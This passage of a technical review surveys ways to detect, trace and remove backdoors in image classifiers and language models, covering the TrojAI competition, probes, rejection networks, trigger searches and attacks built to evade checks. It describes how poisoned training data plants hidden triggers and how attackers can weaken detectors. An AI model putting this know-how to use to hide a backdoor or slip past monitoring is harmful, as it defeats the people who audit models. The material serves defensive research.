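Mahmoud and colleagues found that how well their transferred version of the yes-or-no probe detected a backdoor did not match how strongly steering with it affected the model's behavior. On the country backdoor in Qwen3-8B, the probe was a fairly good detector, with an AUROC of 0.826, but steering against it reduced the attack's success by only 38%. On the sentiment backdoor, it was slightly worse than chance at detection (0.470), yet steering along it produced the attacker's answer on every clean prompt. Strong steering may have effects that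 have little to do with the backdoor, so the sentiment result is weak evidence that the direction is part of the backdoor's mechanism.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that the effects of steering vectors can be unpredictable. One vector produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Two vectors that each worked for one task produced a third, unrelated behaviour when added together. Hewitt accepts that linear probes work well, but argues that changing a direction need not have a simple effect, even if the direction is easy to read.

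Steering is still useful for checking an explanation. If subtracting a feature stops the attack and leaves ordinary answers intact, the feature probably plays some part in the backdoor, which a high AUROC alone cannot show. An operator who only wants to block triggered prompts can do without that evidence but needs a low false alarm rate and a direction that works on the model in question. The *Ghost Hunt* steering result doesn't establish either.

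## Competitions on models the detector has not seen

In most laboratory experiments, the researchers who design a check also choose the attacks. In the TrojAI programme, contracted teams wrote detectors, while a separate test team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner laboratories made the models and kept most of the answers secret. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 trained models, from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. About half of the models had backdoors.

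### Sealed models and separate rounds

The programme ran in rounds, each on one task, such as classifying images or answering questions. In a typical detection round, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set on its own machines, where a team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and see its score. A team could use those scores to tune its detector to the test set, so NIST also kept a holdout set to check for this.

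Teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, which NIST ran on the sealed models without a network connection. Team members could not inspect these models or intervene, so the score measured only the software's performance. NIST also reduced the training sets over time, in some rounds to one clean model and one backdoored model.

A detector in these rounds assesses a whole model, which fits IARPA's aim of finding backdoors before anyone deploys the model. The mitigation rounds, which began in the programme's final year, introduced checks on individual inputs. In the mitigation rounds, a team's software receives a model, sometimes with a little sample data, but no information about whether the model has a backdoor. The software returns a version meant to be safe, which may include a step that rejects or alters inputs at test time. NIST then runs that version on clean and triggered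 inputs.

The image mitigation round had 24 test models and the language-model round had 21. Neither had a holdout set, so the programme provides much less evidence about test-time checks than about whole-model detectors.

### A check learned from 288 networks

STRIP and TeCo, two of the image checks from the laboratory experiments, use scoring rules that their designers wrote. SRI, a research institute that led one of the TrojAI teams, instead trained a neural network to learn a rule from labelled examples. This rejection network is strictly supervised, because each example is labelled as containing a trigger or not. The examples come from other models, so a defender doesn't need any triggered inputs for the suspect model.

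SRI trained the detector on 288 street-sign classifiers from a September 2022 round. The classifiers differed in architecture, in the number of classes and in the signs they recognised. Half had backdoors triggered by one or more patches, each causing a particular wrong label. SRI used up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images per model, plus 300 random clean images from across the models as references.

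The check works as follows:

1. Run the suspect model on the new image and record its activations, a list v of h numbers.
2. Run the same model on n reference images and record a table U of activations, with n rows and h columns.
3. Pair each number in U with the number in v for the same neuron.
4. Feed the pairs to the rejection network, which alternates small calculations on each pair with steps that combine information across neurons and reference images. It averages the results into a single decision to accept or reject.

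The references give the network examples of ordinary activations in this particular model. Xian and colleagues also compared an image's features with those of clean images, but they used a fixed distance formula, whereas SRI's network can learn from known backdoors which differences matter.

With one reference image, the network's decisions were 81% accurate. Accuracy rose to 87% with 10 references, 89% with 100 and 90% with 300, so most of the improvement came from the first ten.

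SRI also built a version that corrects the activations so that the model can give the right answer despite the trigger, and used it to test the effect of unsuitable references. With 300 references from the right domain, the attack success rate was 17.8%. With references from another domain, it was 29.0%, and accuracy on clean images fell from about 97% to 90–91%.

When SRI replaced five of the 300 references with poisoned ones at the time of use, the attack success rate rose to 25.7%. Accuracy on clean images did not fall, so a defender with a slightly contaminated reference set could lose some protection without noticing. Adding five poisoned references during training had less effect, with an attack success rate of 19.8%.

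### Why neuron order must not matter

The neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the order of the layer's activations but not the function the model computes.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a trigger changes their activations from (1, 2, 0) to (1, 2, 9). In another model, the neuron that responds to the trigger might come first, giving (9, 1, 2). A check trained to flag a high third number would miss this trigger. An attacker could also shuffle the neurons on purpose. SRI therefore designed its network so that the order of the neurons or the reference images doesn't affect the decision.

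This restriction also leaves much less to learn. A general quadratic function of N activations has N² + N + 1 coefficients. If the order of the activations must not matter, the function has to take the form

f(x) = a + b Σ xᵢ + c Σ xᵢ² + d (Σ xᵢ)²,

which has only four. For 1,000 neurons, that is a reduction from 1,001,001 coefficients to four. SRI's network is more flexible than a quadratic, but the same principle helps it learn from a few hundred models.

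The order of a model's weights can greatly affect whole-model detectors. One detector took the weights as an ordered list and used a linear boundary to separate clean models from backdoored ones. On networks trained from random starting weights, its AUROC was 0.54 for handwritten digits and 0.44 for traffic signs. Sorting the weights within each block by value raised the AUROC to 0.87 and 0.90.

Sorting can also discard useful information, because networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model largely keep their neurons in the same places. In one comparison on such networks, which were street-sign networks from the September 2022 round, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80. Sorting may therefore have made SRI's rejection network less accurate on the models it was trained on, while letting it work on models whose neurons are in a different order.

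### Scoring a check that rejects inputs

A check that rejects everything stops every attack but makes the model useless. The mitigation rounds therefore used a fidelity score that combines the reduction in the attack success rate (ASR) with the accuracy that remains on clean inputs:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

For example, suppose a defence reduces the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%. The first factor is (0.95 − 0.19)/0.95 = 0.8 and the second is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9, so the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model without a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so the fidelity depends only on the loss of accuracy.

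SRI compared its methods with weight pruning, which deletes some of the model's weights to try to remove the backdoor. The table gives the results for the image mitigation round, with 300 reference images for SRI's methods.

| Method | Attack success rate | Clean-image accuracy, backdoored models | Clean-image accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
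| Rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Activation correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the fidelity of activation correction as 0.94 in their text and 0.97 in their table. The lower figure is probably right, because the table's other columns imply a fidelity of 0.94 if half the models were clean and all the models and attacks worked almost perfectly beforehand. The same calculation reproduces the scores for pruning and rejection.

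Under those assumptions, a defence that did nothing would score 0 on the backdoored models and 1 on the clean ones, for an average of 0.5. Pruning, at 0.52, was therefore hardly better than leaving the models alone. The same caution applies to the language-model round, which used a general knowledge test in place of accuracy. Its best entry also scored 0.52 and left the attack success rate at 66%. An entry under the name of NIST's example software scored 0.45, with an attack success rate of 76%.

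Fidelity scores also aren't directly comparable with scores from other competitions. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a later competition on neutralising backdoors, uses the geometric mean of usefulness and mitigation. If it measured the two factors the same way, the defence with factors of 0.8 and 0.9 would score 0.85 there instead of 0.72.

Rejection did much better than pruning, but its false alarm rate may be too high for routine use. If the accuracy figures count rejected images as errors, the check could have rejected up to 9% of clean images on clean models and up to 16% on backdoored ones. If a backdoored model received 10,000 images, ten of them containing the trigger, the check would stop about eight of those ten but could also reject about 1,600 clean images. A single flag would be very weak evidence that the model had a backdoor.

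### Overfitting to known backdoors

A detector fitted to known backdoors may learn features specific to those examples instead of features that backdoors share. TrojAI's test teams measured this for detectors that classify whole models. They did not run the same tests on SRI's rejection network.

A detector gives the probability that each model has a backdoor. The main score in the early rounds was cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and a team passed a round by scoring below 0.345. The testers ran the detectors from the February 2021 image-classification round on that round's training, test and holdout models.

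One team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout sets. Its next entry did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and beat the round. In the results the testers describe, teams did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set. The teams had therefore overfitted to the published training models, but repeated submissions had apparently not led them to overfit to the sealed test set.

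The testers also ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the other rounds' models. One team's detectors from the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. SRI's detectors from February 2021 did well on their own round's models but not on those from either earlier round. A team that included Purdue University improved over time, and some of its last detectors worked well on two of the rounds and reasonably on the third. Because all three rounds used image classification, none of the detectors had to transfer from images to text.

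Methods could also fail after being retrained for a new round. The detector that treats weights as an ordered list had an AUROC of 0.96 in an object-detection round in August 2022 but 0.52 in another six months later, when a different method reached 0.93. Detection can transfer between triggers under simpler conditions. In an experiment with small clothing classifiers, the version with sorted weights reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the training models had one trigger, such as a checkerboard, and the test models had another, such as a watermark.

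Combining detectors from several teams also helped. For the December 2020 round, a classifier that used the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148 on holdout models. Similar classifiers restricted to one team's detectors had cross-entropies about 0.08 to 0.23 higher on average.

In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean test models set off false alarms in at least half of the teams' best detectors. In one image round and one text round, these models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. In the text round, half of the 36 such models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews. The testers could not tell whether the reviews had created trigger-like weaknesses in the models or were just unfamiliar to the detectors.

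### Probes on the programme's language models

The test teams also examined whether activations reveal that a backdoor is active. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute studied 40 language models that NIST had made for a round in April 2024. In the backdoored models, one or more fixed trigger phrases led to fixed responses. For each trigger and layer, the researchers fitted a difference-of-means probe like Anthropic's, but they used prompts with and without the attacker's actual trigger.

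The researchers cut each triggered prompt off right after the trigger and gave the probe the activations at the last token, so a probe could do well just by recognising the trigger's last word. To test for this, they made a second set of clean prompts that ended in that word without the rest of the trigger. Probes fitted with these prompts did no better than chance before the first layer, but most improved and then levelled off by about the fourth.

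When the researchers used the best layer for each trigger, the mean AUROC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993, whichever clean prompts they used. These figures are a little optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer from the test results.

Almost all of the difference between probes came from where NIST had put the attacker's response in the training examples. The mean AUROC was 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.865 corresponds to catching about 22% of positive prompts at a 1% false alarm rate.

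A prompt counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the response appeared within the next 50 tokens. Even a probe that recognised every trigger would lose points if the response did not follow in time, which may explain part of the gap.

These results show that the activations contain the information, but the probes needed the exact trigger to find it. In a less guided search, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on one clean and one backdoored question-answering model and looked for features linked to the trigger "playfully". The differences they found also appeared with harmless text, so they could not link any feature to the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues did find such features in other models, but they did so by giving the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored copy.

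### Backdoors that often fail

NIST admitted a backdoored model to a round only if the backdoor worked reliably. In the April 2024 language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. Attackers may not need such reliability, since a trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Less reliable backdoors may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave fainter traces in the model.

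The test team checked whether whole-model detectors could recognise weaker backdoors by trying them on models that NIST had left out of the official rounds. For the August 2023 question-answering round, the official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely their answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's. Most of the models with weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on these models, with a median fall in AUROC of less than 0.05.

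In the April 2024 round, four teams' best detectors ranked the official test models perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but their scores varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was about as good as guessing. The exact scores are uncertain with so few models, but a perfect result on reliable backdoors clearly did not guarantee a good one on weaker backdoors.

The probes' AUROC had no consistent relationship with attack success. The correlation was 0.48 among backdoors trained with the response immediately after the trigger, and −0.20 among those trained with the response anywhere later.

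### Who supplies the triggered examples?

Reese and colleagues question whether a defence can realistically depend on triggered examples, since attackers don't normally disclose their triggers. Competition teams had an advantage because a known percentage of the training models in the image mitigation round had a backdoor with a known trigger, according to the models' public entry, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024).

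The objection applies most directly to the probes, which used examples of the trigger they had to recognise. It also applies to Kaneko's theorem, which assumes labelled observations.

SRI's rejection network avoids part of the problem because its triggered examples come from other models. But SRI trained it on patches, and Reese and colleagues do not break down its scores by type of trigger. The network's fidelity of 0.79 is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds of trigger, such as the warping that the frequency classifier could barely detect.

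Having triggered examples can greatly improve detection. One of SRI's whole-model detectors used only summaries of the models' weights and had an AUROC of 0.68 on the September 2022 street-sign networks. A version that used gradients, which measure how small changes to the weights would affect the model's error on triggered inputs, scored 0.90. The same change raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.91 for models that detect malicious PDF files. In the harder object-detection round, the gradient version scored only 0.51. SRI suggests that its triggered inputs may not have activated the backdoors, or that the triggers varied too much to leave a consistent pattern.

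Other teams built checks that don't need triggered examples. Boston University's check compares the model's normal confidence in its answer with its average confidence over five runs with some neurons randomly switched off. A smaller difference is more suspicious. Two checks from Peraton, a technology contractor, alter clean inputs in various ways and record how the model's outputs change. They reject a new input if altering it changes the outputs in a way that falls outside the normal range. Peraton's checks become more accurate if the designer assumes a particular kind of trigger, such as a photo filter instead of a coloured shape, but that assumption may also be wrong.

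## From a flagged input to the model and its training data

A single flag hardly changes the odds that a model has a backdoor. Suppose a check catches 90% of triggered inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the check flags 5.0085% of the inputs to a backdoored model and 5% of the inputs to a clean one. Flags are therefore only 1.0017 times as common on the backdoored model.

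A pattern among the flags is much better evidence. Suppose 8 of 500 flagged prompts contain the same odd phrase, which appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the flags had nothing to do with the phrase, we would expect about 0.05 of the 500 prompts to contain it. The phrase is almost certainly related to the flags, but the model may still be clean. A check that looks for unfamiliar activations could also flag prompts that contain a new product name, and ordinary faults can cause clusters of flags. The operator can then test the hypothesis that the phrase makes the model misbehave.

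### Testing a suspected trigger

An operator can test the hypothesis in five steps:

1. Collect the flagged inputs, the model's outputs, and some unflagged inputs from the same period.
2. Compare the two groups and look for a feature that is common only among the flagged inputs.
3. Remove that feature from the flagged inputs, change as little else as possible, and run the model again.
4. Add the feature to fresh clean inputs and run the model on them. Repeat this with unrelated features of similar size as controls.
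5. Run the same inputs through a reference model that should not have the backdoor.

Step 4 needs fresh inputs because the operator chose the hypothesis by looking at the flagged ones, but it doesn't need many. If the phrase has no effect, then whenever only one prompt in a pair makes the model misbehave, that prompt is equally likely to be the version with the phrase or the version without it. With ten such pairs, the chance that the version with the phrase causes the misbehavior every time is 1 in 1,024.

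Adding a suspected trigger can be more informative than removing it, because the operator may know the trigger only roughly. Li and colleagues used existing tools to estimate image triggers from backdoored models. The estimates can look quite different from the real triggers, but when they were added to clean images, the models classified 94% to 100% of those images as the attacker's target class. The researchers warn that subtracting an estimate from a triggered image is unlikely to remove the real trigger completely, so the model may still misclassify the image. If the misbehaviour continues after step 3, the operator may therefore have removed the wrong thing.

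The controls matter because some models misbehave when almost anything is added to the input. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger-finding methods on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models. When they added random tokens to harmful requests for a Llama-3.1-8B model, the median token made it comply with 53% of the requests. In a Qwen3-4B model backdoored to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random candidate triggers changed the label. An operator who tried only one suspected phrase on that model would probably have mistaken the phrase for the trigger.

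The choice of reference model affects what step 5 can show. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to plant five different backdoors. For each, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks every token by how closely its internal representation matches what the model learned to respond to during fine-tuning. It ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control model, which had no backdoor. A comparison with the original model would have looked like a detection, but it would have shown only that the fine-tuned model had learned to recognise the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that someone still has to check whether a candidate trigger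 switches on the behaviour.

Operators rarely have a control like that. At best, they usually have the public model that the suspect was fine-tuned from. If that model also misbehaves when given the phrase, the later fine-tuning didn't cause the behavior. If it doesn't, and the suspect misbehaves far more with the phrase than with the controls, the suspect has a hidden rule. This doesn't show whether someone planted the rule on purpose, but the training data may help answer that.

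A defender can also use the confirmed inputs as labelled triggers, since Kaneko proved that with enough representative examples, one can reconstruct a rule installed through poisoned labels.

### Inferring the original class of an image

An operator may also want to know which class the network would have assigned to a flagged image without the trigger. Li and colleagues infer this from the statistical models that their check fits to activations near the network's output. One model is for clean images of the target class, and each other class has its own model, fitted to 100 images with the estimated trigger added. When the network assigns a new image to the target class, the check finds which statistical model best fits the image's activations. If it is the one for "airplane with trigger", the check flags the image and gives "airplane" as its original class.

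The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The attacker had poisoned images from either one class or all nine classes other than the target. Random guessing among nine classes would be right 11% of the time.

| Trigger | Classes poisoned | Detection rate | Original class correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard pattern | One | 99% | 84% |
| Faint chessboard pattern | Nine | 100% | 69% |
| Single pixel | One | 98% | 77% |
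| Single pixel | Nine | 95% | 63% |
| White box | One | 98% | 86% |
| White box | Nine | 100% | 89% |

The check raised no false alarms on clean images of the target class in any of these tests. It is less reliable at identifying the original class of an individual flagged image, but the operator can combine results from many images. If 16 of 20 flagged images seem to have been airplanes, the hidden rule probably applies mainly to airplanes. The operator can test that by adding the estimated trigger to pictures from other classes.

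The choice of layer affects identification of the original class more than it affects detection. For the chessboard pattern in one class, using activations from four convolutional layers earlier barely changed the detection rate but reduced the accuracy of the inferred class from 84% to 53%.

A rival method, Neural Cleanse, fine-tunes the model on 10% of the original clean training set, with the estimated trigger added to some of the images. At its best, it identified the original class in 81% to 94% of cases. But for the white box in nine classes, its accuracy varied from 11% to 81% depending on the learning rate.

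### Using flagged inputs to repair the model

*Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2024) uses flagged images to find and remove the neurons behind a backdoor. The method needs only a batch of 100 unlabelled test images, some of which contain the trigger.

To find the triggered images, the method switches off neurons that respond strongly to each image in turn and counts how many predictions change across the batch. If the image contains the trigger, these neurons tend to include some that the backdoor uses. Switching them off changes the predictions for the other triggered images and for some clean ones, so a high count suggests that the image contains the trigger.

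The method then estimates how much each neuron contributes to the attack and to ordinary accuracy, using Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in performance from adding it, over every possible order of adding the neurons. For example, suppose the attack succeeds 60% of the time with neuron A alone, never with neuron B alone, and 90% of the time with both. If A is added first, A adds 60 points and B adds 30. If B is added first, B adds nothing and A adds 90. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 75 for A and 15 for B.

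A real network has too many possible orders to try, so Guan and colleagues average over 40 random ones. They then prune neurons that contribute a lot to the attack but little to accuracy. The images have no labels, so the method uses the model's original predictions instead.

On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 88.2% to 2.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.3% to 89.7%. Finding the triggered images with TeCo, the check that corrupts images in 15 ways, worked about as well on this network.

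The repair depends heavily on the flags being right. On VGG19, another type of network, TeCo could not reliably separate triggered images from clean ones. Repairs using its flags left the average attack success rate at 65.6%, compared with 2.6% for repairs using the researchers' own detection method. For the small patch trigger, the repair using TeCo's flags did not reduce attack success at all, and accuracy fell by two percentage points.

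An attacker may also use the trigger so rarely that 100 images contain too few examples of it. When only 1% of images had the trigger, Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches, combined both detection methods, and again removed the backdoor.

If a repair stops the flagged behaviour by pruning a few neurons and leaves the model's other behaviour almost intact, the flagged behaviour probably relied on a fairly separate part of the network, as one would expect of a backdoor. But the repair results come from models with known backdoors, so they don't show how the repair would affect a clean model after a batch of false alarms. An operator should keep a copy of the original model, because the repair removes the behaviour that an investigator would want to study.

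### Tracing a triggered input to the training data

An operator who has the training data can try to find the examples that caused the misbehaviour. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) starts from an attack that has already succeeded. It groups training examples by their effect on the model's weights and discards groups that do not seem to contribute to the attack, repeating this until only the suspect examples are left.

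Shan and colleagues achieved over 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall across the attacks they tested. Precision is the share of identified examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method identifies. At these rates, the method would find about 968 of 1,000 poisoned examples and wrongly identify about 16 clean ones as poisoned.

Tracing can be harder when many participants train a model together without pooling their data, because the server can't inspect the training examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this setting, in which the server stores intermediate versions of the model and the participants' updates. After someone reports a misclassified input, the server uses these records to identify the malicious participants. Jia and colleagues also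 found that the method of Shan and colleagues does less well on centrally trained models when the training data are unbalanced.

*UTrace* (2024) suggests that one misclassified input may not be enough to trace some clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples are few and closely resemble legitimate ones. More misclassified inputs might help, which is another reason to keep every confirmed triggered input.

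Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how much each training example contributed to a prediction. However, *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that applying the best existing versions directly fails to identify the poisoned examples accurately in deep networks.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem for language models and, in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, proposed RepT, which compares activations instead. They poisoned 250 of 5,000 ordinary instructions by adding the prefix "TY" and changing the sentiment of the response, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on all 5,000. The trigger worked on more than 99% of 1,000 new prompts in each model.

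RepT gives every training example, and the triggered prompt with its bad response, a signature

h = [H, g].

H is the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The gradient g measures how small changes to the activations at the first token of the response would affect the model's error on that response. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and that of the triggered prompt, so it is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction.

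Of the 250 highest-scoring examples, between 99.7% and 99.9% were poisoned. For seven baseline methods based on weight gradients, the figure was between 4.2% and 7.7%, while random selection would give 5%. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that the baselines failed because clean and poisoned examples are very similar. They also argue that weight gradients spread the effect of one example thinly over billions of numbers, and that the size of the gradients depends strongly on response length.

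This version of the problem is easier in one respect, because every poisoned example has the same prefix as the triggered prompt. RepT may partly be matching that prefix, much as a probe would. RepT also ranks the training examples for any input, including a false alarm, so a high rank doesn't prove that an example is poisoned. The operator has to read the top matches to see whether they share the suspected trigger and an unusual response.

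Retraining without the suspect examples is a stronger test. Training a new model on those examples alone could lead a defender to clear them by mistake. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples may not learn the backdoor, even though the same examples reliably plant it when mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. The clean examples apparently help the model learn that the trigger is what matters.

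Retraining can also fail to remove a backdoor if the tracing misses too many poisoned examples. At a recall of 96.8%, a dataset with 10,000 poisoned examples would still contain 320 after the clean-up. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in their language models, although their attack was of a different kind.

### Searching for a trigger without an example

An auditor who examines a model before anyone uses it has no triggered input and has to search for one. In the *ToxScreen* tests, the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model. The backdoored models come from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their backdoors make them stop refusing requests, label harmful prompts as safe, give negative answers, or criticise a particular person.

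The most successful search was simple. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. In some of the failures, many other tokens had a stronger effect than the trigger, which ranked only 345th in one Qwen3-4B model.

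These results show that an auditor can often recognise the trigger in a list of candidates, but a real auditor would first have to produce a list that contains it. The researchers also inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. Three methods that use gradients to build candidates from scratch never found the trigger. They instead produced general jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its safeguards.

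Even with a list of 24,000 candidate tokens, testing each one on 150 prompts takes about 3.6 million runs of the model. If the trigger were a pair of these tokens, there would be 576 million ordered pairs to try. An operator who has already noticed a suspicious phrase in flagged inputs can test it with 300 runs, by running the same 150 prompts with and without the phrase.

Hughes and colleagues also looked for a way to distinguish planted triggers from jailbreaks. They measure how strongly a behaviour such as refusal shows in the activations, and call this B. They then calculate

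M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how small changes to the input x alter the effect of the weights θ on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strong this link is at its strongest. For each candidate, they divide σ₁ with the candidate in the prompt by σ₁ without it. Planted triggers tended to reduce σ₁ more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

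An auditor may not need the exact trigger if the model also reacts to similar inputs. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the planted trigger was a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour in up to 97% of cases.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use this kind of spillover to search for a hidden behaviour, again without knowing what it is. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy shouldn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on other prompts and add up 1 minus the cosine similarity of their activations over all layers to measure how much the activations still differ.

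They tested this on eight backdoored models, ranking 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the two models differed. One backdoored model's trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. A group of prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. An auditor who read the highest-ranked groups could have guessed what to test next.

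Haselhorst and colleagues score the rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top. If only one group were relevant, the score would be 1 for ranking it first, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged 0.17 to 0.31.

The signal was much stronger for prompts that contained the actual trigger than for near misses. In the Harry Potter model, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored 3.7. In a model that makes sexist remarks in reply to racist prompts, the figures were 10.4 and 0.5, so near misses alone would hardly have stood out.

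An auditor who knows nothing about the trigger would probably get somewhat worse rankings, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also helps little in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. In the two models whose triggers were meaningless suffixes, the differences were concentrated in harmful requests. An auditor could learn from this that something had changed in how the model refuses, but not what the suffix was. Some of the difference may also be harmless, since separately trained models refuse in different ways.

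A third approach is to try a short list of guesses. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) tested this on adapters, small add-on modules that people share online for customising language models. The adapters made a model classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to override its instructions. With the backdoored adapters, the model labelled hostile prompts as harmless if they cited a particular internet standard.

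Lelle put each of 21 prefixes in front of hostile prompts and recorded how often each adapter classified the prompts as harmless. One detection score is the average of these rates, and another is the highest rate minus the average. Both scores separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones.

But the 21 prefixes included the real trigger and five similar citations. The results therefore overstate what a defender without the trigger could find, especially for narrow backdoors that respond to little else. Removing only the trigger made no difference, because the similar citations still set off the backdoors. When Lelle removed those too, the two scores detected 25 and 26 of the 30 adapters, and those they missed all had weak backdoors. In one adapter with a medium-strength backdoor, the gap between the highest rate and the average fell from 0.44 to 0.05, not far above the threshold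 of 0.028.

The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence, because Lelle set the thresholds using the same four clean adapters. Even with thresholds fixed in advance, a test that flags half of all clean adapters would flag none of the four about 6% of the time.

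## Tests against models built to evade a check

In most experiments so far, researchers planted backdoors without trying to hide them from the check they were testing. An adaptive test assumes the attacker knows the check and has prepared for it. Real attackers could often do this, because most checks are public. Abad and colleagues found that about 80% of the defence papers they reviewed come with source code.

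### Why a high score may not last

Every check relies on a difference between triggered and clean inputs. STRIP relies on the prediction for a triggered image staying the same when the image is blended with others, and a probe relies on the activations of triggered and clean inputs lying far apart. A test on standard backdoors measures how large the difference is when nobody has tried to reduce it. Published work describes models in which the difference a given check relies on is much smaller.

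Suppose a check has an AUROC of 0.98, and the scores of clean and triggered inputs form bell curves of equal width. The centres of the curves are then 2.9 standard deviations apart, and the check catches about 72% of triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of 1%. If an attacker halves the distance between the centres, the AUROC is still 0.85, but the detection rate at the same false alarm rate falls to 19%. Another check with an AUROC of 0.98 might rely on a difference that no attacker can shrink without breaking the backdoor, but the standard test would not distinguish between the two checks.

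Zeng and colleagues effectively ran an adaptive test of their own frequency classifier by trying it on a smooth trigger, and the classifier missed nearly half of the triggered traffic signs. Pichler and colleagues proved that, in the setting they analysed, every check can be defeated by some attack, but their theorem doesn't establish whether a realistic attacker could find that attack.

About 58% of the papers reviewed by Abad and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Yet the review's introduction describes tests against adaptive attackers as almost non-existent. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless many papers discuss an adaptive attacker without seriously testing against one. The standard tests are also dated, since the newest of the five most common attacks is from 2021.

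Adaptive tests can't replace ordinary ones, because a check that withstands a difficult attack may fail against an easy one. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, the simple attack of Gu and colleagues still had a 93.8% success rate against one clustering defence.

An adaptive attack can also do worse than a non-adaptive one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studied a related problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. It tested three attack methods against eight defences, using an adaptive and a non-adaptive version of each attack. The adaptive version did worse in eight of the 24 combinations. The success of an adaptive attack is therefore only a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

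### How functional attribution works

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, proposed a check that tests whether the model's answer to a new input depends on the weights in the same way as its answers to trusted inputs. The check doesn't use activations, because attackers can make the activations of triggered inputs look normal.

For example, a network may recognise trucks partly by their wheels. If a small change to the weights weakens its wheel detector, its confidence drops on many truck pictures at once. When it classifies an airplane as a truck because of a white box in the picture, that answer doesn't depend on the wheel detector, so its confidence changes under different weight changes.

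The check works as follows:

1. Divide a collection of trusted inputs into two groups, one to guide the changes to the weights and one for comparison.
2. Run the model on the comparison inputs and the new input, and record its answers. Treat these answers as the correct labels, since the true label of the new input is unknown.
3. Make a long series of small random changes to the weights, while keeping them close to their original values and the error on the guiding inputs low.
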